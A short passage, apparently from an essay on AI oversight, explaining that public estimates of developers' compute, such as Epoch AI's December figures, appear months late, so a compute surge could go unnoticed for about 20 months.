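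Public estimates of how much compute each developer uses also arrive late. Epoch AI's dataset gives figures for December of each year, and the December 2025 figures came out in September 2026. On the same schedule, a jump in compute in January 2026 would first appear in September 2027, 20 months later. A company whose compute quadrupled every year would have ten times as much by then.
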